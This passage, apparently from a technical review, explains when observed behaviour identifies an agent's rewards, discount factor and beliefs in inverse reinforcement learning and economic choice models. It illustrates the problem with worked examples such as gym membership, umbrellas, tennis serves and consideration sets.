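| Without deposit | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 60% | 41% |
| With deposit | 2 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 60% | 1% |

Someone who watches only this woman cannot tell which row describes her. A less patient person would behave very differently under the two rewards, because with a discount factor of 0.5 a refund of 10 next month is worth only 5 now, and few such people would pay 9 for it.

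Changing the transition probabilities can also distinguish the two rows. Ng, Harada and Russell let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. The gym then charges the deposit only when someone becomes a member, and shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever the transition probabilities. But a shaped reward of the form r(s,a) is calculated from the old probabilities. If half of all applications to join began to fail, every applicant would still pay the full 9 under the second row.

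### Fixing the missing numbers by assumption

Economists usually supply the missing numbers themselves. In each state they choose an anchor action, whose reward they treat as known. If the anchor action a_s pays nothing, the reward formula becomes

V(s) = −log π(a_s|s) + β Σ T(s′|s,a_s) V(s′)

This is one linear equation per state, and because β is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. Once the observer has V, the original formula gives the reward of every other action. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement, the anchor action is to replace the engine, and the analyst takes the cost of a new engine as given. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of serialised fiction, in which the anchor action is to give up on a story. Because a reader who quits gets nothing from the story then or later, the analysts can separate enjoyment of the current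 episode from anticipation of the next.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can make predictions about a new environment wrong. Both descriptions are right, but the second matters more to anyone who wants the true reward. Suppose the gym member has paid a deposit, and an analyst assumes that leaving and staying out both give zero reward. The analyst will recover the first row of the table and fit her behaviour perfectly, but will then predict that a person with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 joins in 41% of months, when the true figure is 1%.

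If no action is a suitable anchor, the analyst can instead specify a weighted average of the rewards in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this makes the reward unique. The average can come from data. In medicine, for example, separate records might show how patients in each condition usually fare under standard care. Using these records replaces a guess with a measurement, but still assumes that the doctors were trying to improve the recorded outcome.

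Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Immediate rewards then cancel when the observer compares two actions in the same state:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] V(s′)

The agent's choices now directly reveal differences in future value. For the case where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give a simple test of whether this is enough to identify the reward. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same starting state. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. This condition fails if, for example, mornings and evenings alternate whatever the agent does. The agent then never chooses between a morning and an evening, so its choices can't show which it prefers.

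This assumption, unlike an anchor, can conflict with the data. If the gym member's reward depended only on whether she was a member, her log-odds of staying in and of staying out would sum to zero. They sum to 2, because leaving and joining each give 1 less reward than staying put.

Where the assumption is reasonable, the reward recovered under it can be useful in a new environment. Rawat and Rust cite experiments by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a four-legged robot "ant". When the researchers disabled two of its legs, an ant trained to match the expert's behaviour failed completely, but one trained on a reward that the algorithm had separated from the potential developed a new crawling gait. Kang cautions that the guarantee behind this separation also requires deterministic transitions, enough connections between states, and training that reaches its exact optimum.

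### Two discount factors or two environments

The observer can also collect different behaviour instead of assuming the missing numbers. Take two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors, different transition probabilities, or both. The reward formula applies to each of them, and the two results must agree. For every state and action, therefore,

V₁(s) − β₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) − V₂(s) + β₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′) = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)

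The observer knows the right-hand side from the two policies. The left-hand side has 2|S| unknown values, constrained by |S||A| equations.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch call the two decision problems value-distinguishing if the left-hand side can be zero for every state and action only when V₁ or V₂ is constant. They prove that, for such a pair, either no reward function fits both policies or the policies determine the reward function up to a constant. They assume that both agents follow the softmax rule exactly, and that the observer knows the noise level, both discount factors, both sets of transition probabilities and both complete policies.

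This condition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. The coefficients of the unknown values form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the largest number of linearly independent rows, is 2|S| − 1. The rank cannot be 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

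### A worked example with two states

In the gym example, let V be the value function of the impatient person (β = 0.5) and W that of the patient one (β = 0.9). Write M for member and N for non-member. The four equations have these left-hand sides:

| State and action | Left-hand side |
|---|---|
| Member, stay | 0.5V(M) − 0.1W(M) |
| Non-member, stay | 0.5V(N) − 0.1W(N) |
| Member, switch | V(M) − 0.5V(N) − W(M) + 0.9W(N) |
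| Non-member, switch | V(N) − 0.5V(M) − W(N) + 0.9W(M) |

The two "stay" rows add up to the same expression as the two "switch" rows, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, which makes the rank 3. With two states, 2|S| − 1 is also 3, so the two policies identify the reward up to a constant.

Suppose that the true rewards are those without a deposit. The impatient person joins in 41% of her months as a non-member and leaves in 16% of her months as a member, while the patient one joins in 60% and leaves in 8%. Solving the equations gives V(M) − V(N) = 1.29 and W(M) − W(N) = 1.58. For the impatient person, the reward formula then gives a reward for staying a member that is higher than the reward for staying out by log(0.84/0.59) + 0.5 × 1.29, or 1.0, which is correct. Rewards with a deposit no longer fit the data, because the deposit would have changed her behaviour.

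Now suppose that the gym decides by lottery who will be a member next month, whatever anyone chooses. In each state, "stay" and "switch" then lead to the same future and produce the same left-hand side, so the four rows have rank at most 2 and identification fails. Patience makes no difference to choices that have no effect on the future, so the two people behave identically and observing the second adds no information. We can still infer from their choices whether each prefers staying to switching within a state, but not whether either would rather be a member.

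### Where the rank condition holds and fails

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank reached the required 35 every time. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid in which a random move replaced the chosen one with probability 20% in one version and 40% in the other. In the same grid, it held when only the discount factor changed. When only the discount factor differs, the condition is the same as the one for recovering a state-only reward from a single agent, which requires that the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects on the next state.

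In realistic problems, there is often something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or the state of the economy. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents then cannot identify the full reward, even if the weather behaves differently in each environment. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may love or hate rainy days, apart from getting wet. Since she cannot make rain more or less likely, this feeling never affects her choices. The ambiguity may not harm predictions of her behaviour, but it matters for measuring how happy she is.

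In an example from finance, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for outside reasons. The model has 400 states, so the condition requires a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. The reward became identifiable once the researchers assumed that it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, all of which were known, so that only the three weights were left to find.

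Passing the rank test does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If the two gym-goers had discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, the rank would still be 3, but their joining rates would differ by only about half a percentage point. An observer would need tens of thousands of months of data from each to detect the difference reliably. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recommend checking how close the equations are to being redundant, because near-redundancy can turn small errors in the estimated policies into large errors in the reward. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make a matrix appear to have a higher rank than it does, and Rolland and colleagues calculate the margin needed to rule this out.

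A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Suppose the gym is about to close for good, after which membership will be worth nothing. In the last month, the future no longer matters, so the member's log-odds depend only on the difference in immediate reward between staying and switching. A month earlier, her choices also depend on how much better it is to start the last month as a member, which provides the missing comparison between the two states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that behaviour before a known deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state and its possible routes differ enough in how long they spend in each. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know what each final state is worth.

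### When the discount factor is unknown

All of these results assume that the observer knows the discount factors, which is rarely the case. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that economists usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. The choice matters because, without further restrictions, for any discount factor, some reward function fits the data.

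Researchers who want to estimate patience often look for a variable that affects a person's future rewards but not the immediate one. One example is a patient's spending so far in the year under Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme. In data that Abbring and Daljord discuss, patients paid 25% of the cost of further drugs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead will start to economise as spending approaches the $2,510 threshold, while one who cares only about the present will not cut back before reaching it. If a given prescription is worth the same to the patient at two levels of spending below the threshold, any difference in purchases must come from concern about the future. The assumption of equal worth is called an exclusion restriction because it excludes spending so far from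 the immediate reward.

Abbring and Daljord prove that, in general, such a restriction only narrows the discount factor to a set of isolated values, with finitely many outside any given neighbourhood of 1. Many researchers had thought it was enough to identify the discount factor. In an example with three states and two choices, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the data equally well. This can happen because a person's observed response to the future depends on both how much they care about the next period and how much is at stake in it, and the stakes also depend on the discount factor. A lower discount factor can therefore produce the same response if it makes the stakes larger.

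The answer is unique in some common problems, including those in which one action wipes out the effects of the past, as replacing a bus engine does. Even in these problems, the proof assumes that the reward for a reference action is known in every state, up to a constant, so the exclusion restriction does not remove the need for this anchor assumption.

A constant discount factor may also be the wrong model. Many people would take £10 today over £11 tomorrow, yet prefer £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30. Abbring and Daljord note that this pattern, known as present bias, often fits the data better than a constant discount factor does. Hyperbolic discounting models it by giving extra weight to immediate rewards, but the observer must then also work out whether people foresee their own future impatience. In 2015, Fang and Wang proposed identifying such a model with similar exclusion restrictions,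 but Abbring and Daljord argue that Fang and Wang's main result does not establish identification.

Comparing two agents can also give the wrong rewards if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors. Suppose an analyst of the gym data correctly gives the impatient person a discount factor of 0.5 but gives the patient one 0.6 instead of 0.9. The equations still have a solution that fits both people perfectly, but in that solution the reward for staying a member is 3.4 higher than the reward for staying out, when the true difference is 1. The rank condition doesn't prevent this error, because it guarantees only that the solution is unique.

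Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, found the same problem in simulations. They studied experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors, as when some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. In a small test problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors they tried produced a unique reward function that fitted the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions transferred badly to new tasks.

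Adding a third expert solved the problem in Yao and colleagues' simulations. In each of three test problems, they searched a grid of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true values gave a reward function that fitted all three experts. Each new expert adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong discount factors usually lead to a contradiction. This is encouraging, but it is evidence from three small problems, not a general theorem. Extra people would not help in the gym example. The two log-odds of staying always sum to 2, so each person adds only one new piece of information, and also adds one new unknown, their discount factor.

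### What must stay the same

The theorems for combining behaviour from two environments assume that the observations differ only in the transition probabilities and discount factors that the observer has put into the equations. The reward and the way the agent chooses must be the same in both environments. Rolland and colleagues show that the choice rule can come from a broader class than softmax, but the observer still has to know which rule applies. The agent must also understand each environment correctly, or the observer will mistake a false belief for a preference.

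Assuming that two people share a reward is doubtful, since people want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through a change in the environment instead, which makes the assumption safer. But the person needs time to learn how the new environment works, and until then their behaviour may not be optimal in either environment. A change such as a new tax or a new job may also alter what the person wants.

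The redundant equation in the gym example partly tests whether the two people share a reward function. If they do, the log-odds of staying in and the log-odds of staying out must add up to the same total for both people, whatever their discount factors. An observer would notice if, for example, one person found joining more of a nuisance than the other did.

The check cannot detect every difference in taste. Suppose the person who joins in 41% of months is just as patient as the other, with a discount factor of 0.9, but each month she starts as a member is worth 0.57 less to her. She would join and leave exactly as often as the impatient person in the original example, and her log-odds would still sum to 2. An observer who assumed her discount factor was 0.5 would find that a shared reward function fitted both people perfectly, and would wrongly attribute the difference in their behaviour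 to impatience rather than to her weaker liking for the gym.

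## Separating beliefs from preferences

The results for several environments assume that the person's beliefs are correct. If her beliefs are wrong, this may not be detectable from her behaviour, because a suitable change in the rewards can offset any change in the beliefs.

### The exact trade-off

In a one-off choice, an option's expected utility is a sum over the possible states of the world, in which each state contributes its probability times the option's utility there. Multiply every utility in one state by a constant, divide that state's probability by the same constant, and the product is what it was before. The probabilities must still sum to one, so if rain becomes likelier, dry weather becomes less likely and its utilities grow to match. Here are two accounts of the umbrella owner:

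| Account | Weather | Chance | Utility of carrying | Utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rain | 0.2 | −1 | −10 |
| A | Dry | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| B | Rain | 0.4 | −0.5 | −5 |
| B | Dry | 0.6 | −1.33 | 0 |

In both accounts, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of −1 and leaving it has −2, so she carries it on 73% of mornings. Offering her other options, such as a raincoat, a taxi or a bet on the weather, will not distinguish the two accounts. Each option keeps its expected utility once its utilities are rescaled in the same way, so both accounts predict the same choices from every menu.

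In sequential choice, the reward can absorb any difference in beliefs. Suppose a softmax agent has reward r and believes that the transition probabilities are T, which gives her the values Q and V. Now give her any other beliefs, T̂, together with the reward

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T̂(s′|s,a)] V(s′)

If future states keep their old values, action a is now worth r̂(s,a) + β Σ T̂(s′|s,a) V(s′). The T̂ terms cancel, leaving the old Q(s,a), so the old V still solves the planning problem and her policy is the same. This works for every T̂, and potential shaping adds one more free number per state.

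For the patient gym-goer, being a member is worth 1.58 more than not being one. She joins in 60% of the months she starts as a non-member, and the reward for joining is −1. If she thought that half of all applications failed, applying would bring her 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.58 = 0.71 less in future value. Raising the reward for joining to −0.29 would offset this exactly, so she would still join in 60% of months. Even a belief that no application ever succeeds fits her behaviour if she enjoys applying enough (a reward of 0.42). These explanations predict different behaviour only once she learns the true success rate. She would then join in 65% of months if she had thought half of applications failed, but still in 60% if she had known the rate all along.

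### Changing the stakes by a known amount

One way to separate beliefs from preferences is to change the stakes in one state. Suppose the umbrella owner starts wearing a suit that makes getting wet worse by 5, while carrying the umbrella still costs 1 in any weather. The log-odds of carrying it become p(L + 5) − 1. If she gives rain a chance of 0.2 and has L = 10, the log-odds rise from 1 to 2, and she carries the umbrella on 88% of mornings. If she gives rain a chance of 0.5 and has L = 4, they rise from 1 to 3.5, and she carries it on 97%. Dividing the rise by 5 gives p, and pL = 2 then gives L.

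For this to work, the observer must know the size of the extra loss on the same scale as the cost of the umbrella and the noise in her choices. Knowing only that the suit makes a soaking twice as bad would not separate the two explanations, because doubling L raises pL from 2 to 4 under both. The suit must also not change her noise level or her estimate of the chance of rain.

Money could supply the scale. Suppose that paying her £1 to carry the umbrella, whatever the weather, raises the log-odds by 0.5, and that fining her £1 for arriving wet raises them by 0.1. The fine matters only if it rains, so if a pound is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry, p = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In account B, a pound is worth less to her in the rain, and she responds identically to the payment and the fine while believing that the chance of rain is 0.4.

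### Bets and state-dependent utility

Frank Ramsey addressed this problem in *Truth and Probability* (1926) by starting from an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth does not in itself make any outcome better or worse. For most people, a coin landing heads is an example. Suppose someone prefers a good lunch to a poor one, but does not mind whether she gets the good lunch on heads and the poor one on tails or the reverse. She must then think heads and tails are equally likely, however strongly she prefers the good lunch.

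The coin can now measure her utilities. If she is indifferent between outcome B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. Enough of these comparisons would show whether a soaking is 10 times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella or only 4 times. If she is also indifferent between B for certain and a bet that gives A if it rains and C if it doesn't, her probability of rain is (u(B) − u(C))/(u(A) − u(C)).

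This method requires a great deal of control over the choices she is offered. Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the powers of the Almighty, who could offer the subject any course of events and be believed. The value she places on each of A and C must also not depend on whether it rains.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) does not use the coin. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts (options whose outcomes depend on the state) satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. These probabilities are unique only because Savage's representation gives each outcome the same utility in every state.

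Robert Aumann raised an objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Suppose the man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that $100 would be worth 3 units of utility to him if she lived but only 1 if she died. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is then worth 1.5 units to him, and a bet that pays $100 if she dies is worth 0.5. An observer who assumes state-independent utility will conclude that he puts her chance of survival at 75%.

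His choices among such bets can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The axioms require him to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, which he does because he always prefers more money to less, but they allow the difference in utility between two outcomes to vary by state. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and others have therefore argued that Savage's probabilities need not be the person's beliefs, since using the same utility scale in every state is a convention that no choice among acts can test. Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to add hypothetical preferences, such as how the man would bet if he were told that the operation succeeds nine times in ten. These separate beliefs from utilities, but the observer has to trust people's reports of choices they never face.

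### What changes of mind reveal

Jay Lu found a remedy that uses real choices. According to Duraj's *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018), Lu combines a person's preferences before a signal arrives with the varying choices she makes afterwards. The method works because someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction, so her later probabilities must average out to her earlier one.

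Suppose that before the forecast, the umbrella owner values a £1 bet on rain and a £1 bet on dry weather equally. After half of the forecasts, she values the bet on rain four times as highly as the bet on dry weather, and after the other half, a quarter as highly. If a pound is worth the same to her in both states, her probability of rain is 0.5 before the forecast and either 0.8 or 0.2 afterwards, which average 0.5. Now suppose that a pound is worth four times as much to her in dry weather. The same bets then imply a probability of 0.8 before the forecast and either 0.94 or 0.5 afterwards, which average 0.72 rather than 0.8. In this example, the average equals her earlier probability only if a pound is worth the same in both states.

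The observer does not need to see the forecasts. Lu showed in 2016 that, if a person's tastes are stable, an observer can infer the distribution of her beliefs from her random choices. If she must choose between a bet on rain and a safe payment worth a fraction x of the prize, she takes the bet whenever her probability of rain exceeds x. In the example, she would take it always when x is below 0.2, half the time when x is between 0.2 and 0.8, and never when x is above 0.8. The observer has to assume that she updates correctly and that the forecast changes her beliefs but not her tastes. If she overreacts to forecasts, the observer will misjudge what a pound is worth to her.

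Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, use Lu's result to separate what a person knows from what she fears. Their doctor expects others to judge her treatment choice once they know the patient's condition, so she values each result at its benefit minus K times the gap between that result and the best one available. In their example, making an experimental treatment available raises the expected benefit to patients from 6 to 6.5 but widens the expected gap from 2 to 3.5. If K is above 1/3, she would rather not have the option.

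A doctor's preferences over lists of available treatments do not by themselves determine K. Suppose one doctor has K = 1 and sees only a diagnostic report, while another has K = 3, sees the same report, and half the time also learns the patient's condition for certain. By Cheung and Wang's formula, the two doctors rank all lists in the same way. The second doctor's better information makes extra options more useful to her, but her greater fear of scrutiny cancels the gain. Scrutiny doesn't affect which treatment a doctor picks from a given list, so the variation in her picks reveals her information separately from K. Once her information is known, her preferences over lists determine K.

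Records of outcomes can also help separate beliefs from preferences. In an example from Duraj, an employer hires applicants from one group more often than equally capable applicants from another. The employer could be underestimating the second group or could dislike hiring from it. Duraj shows how to recover the employer's beliefs and check them against the facts if the observer also sees how the people hired perform, and sees hiring decisions under varied enough terms. This requires that the employer's private information does not depend on the terms on offer.

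### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Few data sets contain bets like these, and economists have more often assumed rational expectations, which lets the observer estimate the agent's T from records of what followed each action. Only the reward then remains ambiguous, and an anchor action can remove that ambiguity.

An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, review the case for the assumption. People might acquire correct beliefs by watching others face the same decisions first. But this fails if conditions have changed, or if people can see only part of what happened to their predecessors. An and colleagues also cite survey research by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2017), who found that people's expectations of how long they would live differed substantially from actuarial figures. The error led young people to save 30% too little and retired people to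 draw down their savings 15% too slowly.

A wrong assumption about beliefs distorts the inferred preferences. In *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations*, Wang (2014) modelled adult smokers using their own reported survival chances. In judging these chances, the smokers gave less weight to smoking and to their own health than mortality records warranted. When the model allowed for this, it implied that smokers cared more about their health and looked further ahead than a model with rational expectations had implied. Firms can also misjudge their rivals. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study that found significant evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effects of competition substantially too small.

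### Assuming that the reward is known

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), mentioned earlier, fixes the reward and infers the beliefs of elite professionals when they serve. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The researchers used match records to estimate the true chance that each kind of serve lands in and the chance that the server then wins the rally.

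A player who mixes serve directions in equilibrium should find them equally good, since otherwise he could gain by using the better one more often. Anderson and colleagues rejected this hypothesis for most of the ten pairs of opponents. They calculated that the best choice of directions would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%. They held Djokovic's play fixed in this calculation, but in practice he would notice and adapt.

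The researchers then looked for beliefs under which the actual serves would make sense. They traced the lost games mainly to mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, not to an inability to work out the best serve. Given the beliefs the researchers inferred, the players chose serves almost as well as they could.

Even with the reward fixed, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. The beliefs that best explain his serves imply a win rate of 81% if he planned one point at a time, but only 64% if he planned the whole game, which would mean he was oddly pessimistic about a matchup he knew well. Anderson and colleagues chose between these models by how well they fitted the data. Planning for the current point fitted best for four pairs, planning for the current serve for three,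 and planning the whole game for one. For the other two pairs, a purely descriptive model fitted better than all three.

The model estimates these beliefs from both the directions of the serves and their results. A player who divides his serves among three directions reveals that he thinks them about equally good, but not whether he expects to win 60% or 80% of the time. The model also had to fit the results with the same probabilities it used to explain his choices, which pulls the estimated beliefs towards the truth.

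Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, makes the opposite assumption, that players in the same database optimise perfectly. The paper studies how much risk they take on a serve. A safer serve is more likely to land in but less likely to win the point outright. Many players serve more cautiously than would maximise their chance of winning the point, and Dupuy interprets this caution as a taste for winning points through rallies. On this reading, 119 of 151 players put extra weight on rallies, and the effect is statistically significant for 76 of them. Without that taste, their match win rate would be 2.4 percentage points higher and their expected prize money at the US Open would be about $33,000 higher.

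Dupuy supports the interpretation with players' remarks about enjoyment and with the large share of training time they spend on rallies. But a player who wants only to win would also serve too cautiously if they overestimated how often a bold second serve will miss. The two studies concern different decisions, so both could be right. But each study ruled out the other explanation in advance, so Anderson and colleagues could find only mistaken beliefs and Dupuy could find only tastes.

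### Using a deadline to recover beliefs

An and colleagues assume neither correct beliefs nor a known reward. Their method for problems with a final date uses how choices change as that date approaches. The reward and the beliefs must stay constant throughout, which excludes learning. The observer must also know the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, set out the equations for a firm that can repair a machine, which is either in good condition or worn. Let L(t) be the log-odds of repairing it at date t when it is in condition s, and let v(t) be the value of a worn machine relative to a good one. The firm believes that a repair changes the chance of wear at the next date by d. Subtracting the log-odds at one date from those at the date before removes the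 immediate reward, which is the same at both:

L(t) − L(t+1) = βd[v(t+1) − v(t+2)]

The values of v are unknown, but the planning equation links each change in v to the next one, through the observed choice probabilities and one further belief, ρ. This is how much current wear raises the chance of later wear if the firm does nothing. Writing z(t) for the left-hand side and g(t) for a quantity that the observer can calculate from the choice probabilities at dates t and t+1, Liu and Lin reach

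z(1) = βd·g(2) + βρ·z(2)

Three dates give one such equation, and a fourth date gives another. If β is known, two equations are generally enough to solve for d and ρ. One can then recover the reward in the usual way, with an anchor. If the firm's choices do not change as the deadline approaches, every z and g is zero and the method provides no information.

Even in the best case, behaviour does not reveal every belief. If the firm thought that every machine had an extra 5% chance of wear, whatever its condition and whether or not it was repaired, it would make the same choices. Recovering every transition probability therefore requires further information.

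The discount factor β appears only in the products βd and βρ, so different combinations of discount factor and beliefs can produce the same choices. For example, a firm with a discount factor of 0.8 that thinks a repair lowers the chance of wear by d = 0.2, with ρ = 0.5, makes the same choices as one with a discount factor of 0.64, d = 0.25 and ρ = 0.625. An observer can use the equations to find beliefs from a known discount factor, as An and colleagues do, or to find the discount factor from known beliefs, as Liu and Lin do. An observer who knows neither cannot tell whether a firm is impatient or doubts that repairs work.

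Many decisions have no final date, so their choice probabilities do not change over time. For these, An and colleagues need an additional state variable that enters the reward linearly and whose transitions the observer knows. According to the survey of dynamic games, the agent must have rational expectations about this variable, so the method still assumes correct beliefs, but only about one part of the environment.

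An and colleagues applied their approach to American survey data on whether married women work. Low-income households were too optimistic that their incomes would rise. In simulations with correct beliefs, women in low- and middle-income households became more likely to work, and those in high-income households less likely. These conclusions assume that beliefs stay fixed while people live through the events that would correct them. That assumption is harder to accept for income than for a rare purchase.

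Unrecorded differences between people also make it harder to separate beliefs from preferences. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who start with possibly false beliefs about the options and can put effort into learning more. If people differ only in ways the observer records, enough variation in those records identifies even their initial beliefs. If they also differ in unrecorded ways, this result no longer holds unless the observer assumes that their beliefs are not too far from the truth. The observer can still identify the systematic part of their payoffs.

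### Fitting explicit models of mistaken agents

Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have usually modelled a mistaken agent and estimated its beliefs and preferences together. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did so in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their agents plan by the softmax rule but may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, or may discount hyperbolically. The observer starts with prior probabilities for the agent's utilities, beliefs and biases, and updates them by Bayes' rule after watching the agent act.

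In one example, a man looking for lunch takes a route that leads to a vegetarian café, but goes into a doughnut shop along the way. Another branch of the doughnut shop is nearer to where he started. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he would probably have gone there, so a model that allows only random errors has trouble explaining his route. A model with hyperbolic discounting can infer that he set out for the café and gave in to temptation on the way. Or he may not have known about the nearer branch. A man who foresees the temptation might take a longer route to the café to avoid the shop, which would be strange if he had no such weakness.

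Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the same behaviour, and the participants too explained it by temptation and false beliefs. This supports the list of biases as a model of how people interpret one another's behaviour, but not as a model of how people choose. The choice between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well depends on that list and the prior probabilities attached to it. A route past two doughnut shops is informative because the model permits only a few kinds of mistake, and each leads to a different route.

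In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine rely on known rewards instead. They assume that a person who operates a machine badly is acting sensibly on a wrong idea of how the controls work. They first observe the person on training tasks whose rewards they know, and find a single set of believed transition probabilities, T̂, under which the person's actions on all the tasks are nearly optimal. They then hold T̂ fixed and infer what the person wants in a new task.

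Several training tasks are necessary because one policy contains too little information to determine T̂. By the earlier count for 10 states and 3 actions, an unrestricted T̂ would need at least 14 tasks even in principle. Reddy and colleagues can reduce this number by restricting T̂, for example by assuming that the person understands how the world works but mixes up what each control does.

The researchers used the inferred beliefs to assist 12 participants in a game about landing a spacecraft. The software inferred what each player expected a command to do and replaced it with the command that would actually have that effect. Players landed more often and crashed less with this help, which is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful when the goal was known. The method extends to tasks with unknown goals only if people hold the same beliefs in the new task, and their beliefs may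 well have changed as they learned from the earlier ones.

Inverse rational control deals with agents that cannot see the whole state of the world. Such an agent keeps updating an estimate of the state from noisy observations, using its own model of how the world behaves. The observer sees the agent's actions and the true state, but not the agent's observations or estimate. Minhae Kwon, Saurabh Daptardar and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They describe an animal as rational but not optimal, because it chooses the best actions according to a flawed model.

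One method trains a single neural network to act optimally for every combination of internal model and reward in a chosen family. It then uses the network to calculate how probable an animal's recorded movements would be under each combination, after filling in observations the animal might have received. Finally, it adjusts the parameters of the internal model and reward to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. In simulations, the method recovered the true parameters.

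That is an important check on the algorithm, but the simulated agents belonged to the family of models that the method searches. With a real animal, the method chooses between explanations by assuming that the animal plans optimally and that its errors come only from the listed parameters. An animal that stops short of a target may think it has travelled further than it has, or may find the last stretch not worth the effort. Varying the distance can separate these explanations if the model specifies how effort grows with distance, but the answer then depends on how accurate that specification is.

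In a related task, Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018) had people steer through a virtual landscape to a remembered target, and found that they generally went too far. Assuming that the participants wanted to stop at the target, the researchers compared two explanations. The participants might have forgotten part of the distance they had covered, or they might have expected to be moving slowly and so underestimated their speed. The second explanation fit the errors better.

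## Separating attention from value by varying the options

A false belief changes how much a person expects to gain from an option, whereas an option she never notices has no influence on her choice, however good it is. Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a person notices and compares. A shop's records may show what was on the shelf and what each customer bought, but they rarely show which products the customer looked at.

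### The attention-only explanation

If a person may overlook any option at any time, an observer can infer nothing about her preferences from her choices. Suppose a customer buys tea on 60% of her visits, coffee on 30% and cocoa on 10%. She might notice only one drink on each visit and buy it. She would then never compare two drinks, so all six possible rankings fit her purchases equally well.

Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) state in *Revealed Attentional Interference* that any preference ranking can produce any choice probabilities when paired with a suitable pattern of attention. The proof sets the probability of noticing only option x equal to the observed probability of choosing x.

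This explanation resembles the indifferent planner, which returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Observing choices from more menus does not rule this explanation out, because the customer could notice only one option on each menu. To learn anything from a change of menu, the observer must assume something about how attention responds to the change.

### Attention filters

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option a person has not noticed leaves her consideration set unchanged. They call attention with this property an attention filter. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results has one, and so does a buyer who compares only the three cheapest suppliers. Someone who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting also has one, because removing an option she had already decided not to inspect gives her no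 reason to inspect a different one.

In this model, a person has a fixed ranking and always makes the same choice from the same menu. Suppose she chooses x from a menu that includes y, but chooses something else when y is removed. Her consideration set, the options she notices, must have changed, since otherwise she would still choose x. Removing an unnoticed option could not have changed that set, so she must have noticed y and preferred x to it.

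This reasoning can uncover a preference that the choices seem to contradict. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a customer looks only in a supermarket's first aisle, which holds two products. The shop always puts y and z there when it has them. It can't put x in the same aisle as y, because both come in big boxes, and it puts t there only if space is left over. The customer likes t best, followed by x, z and y.

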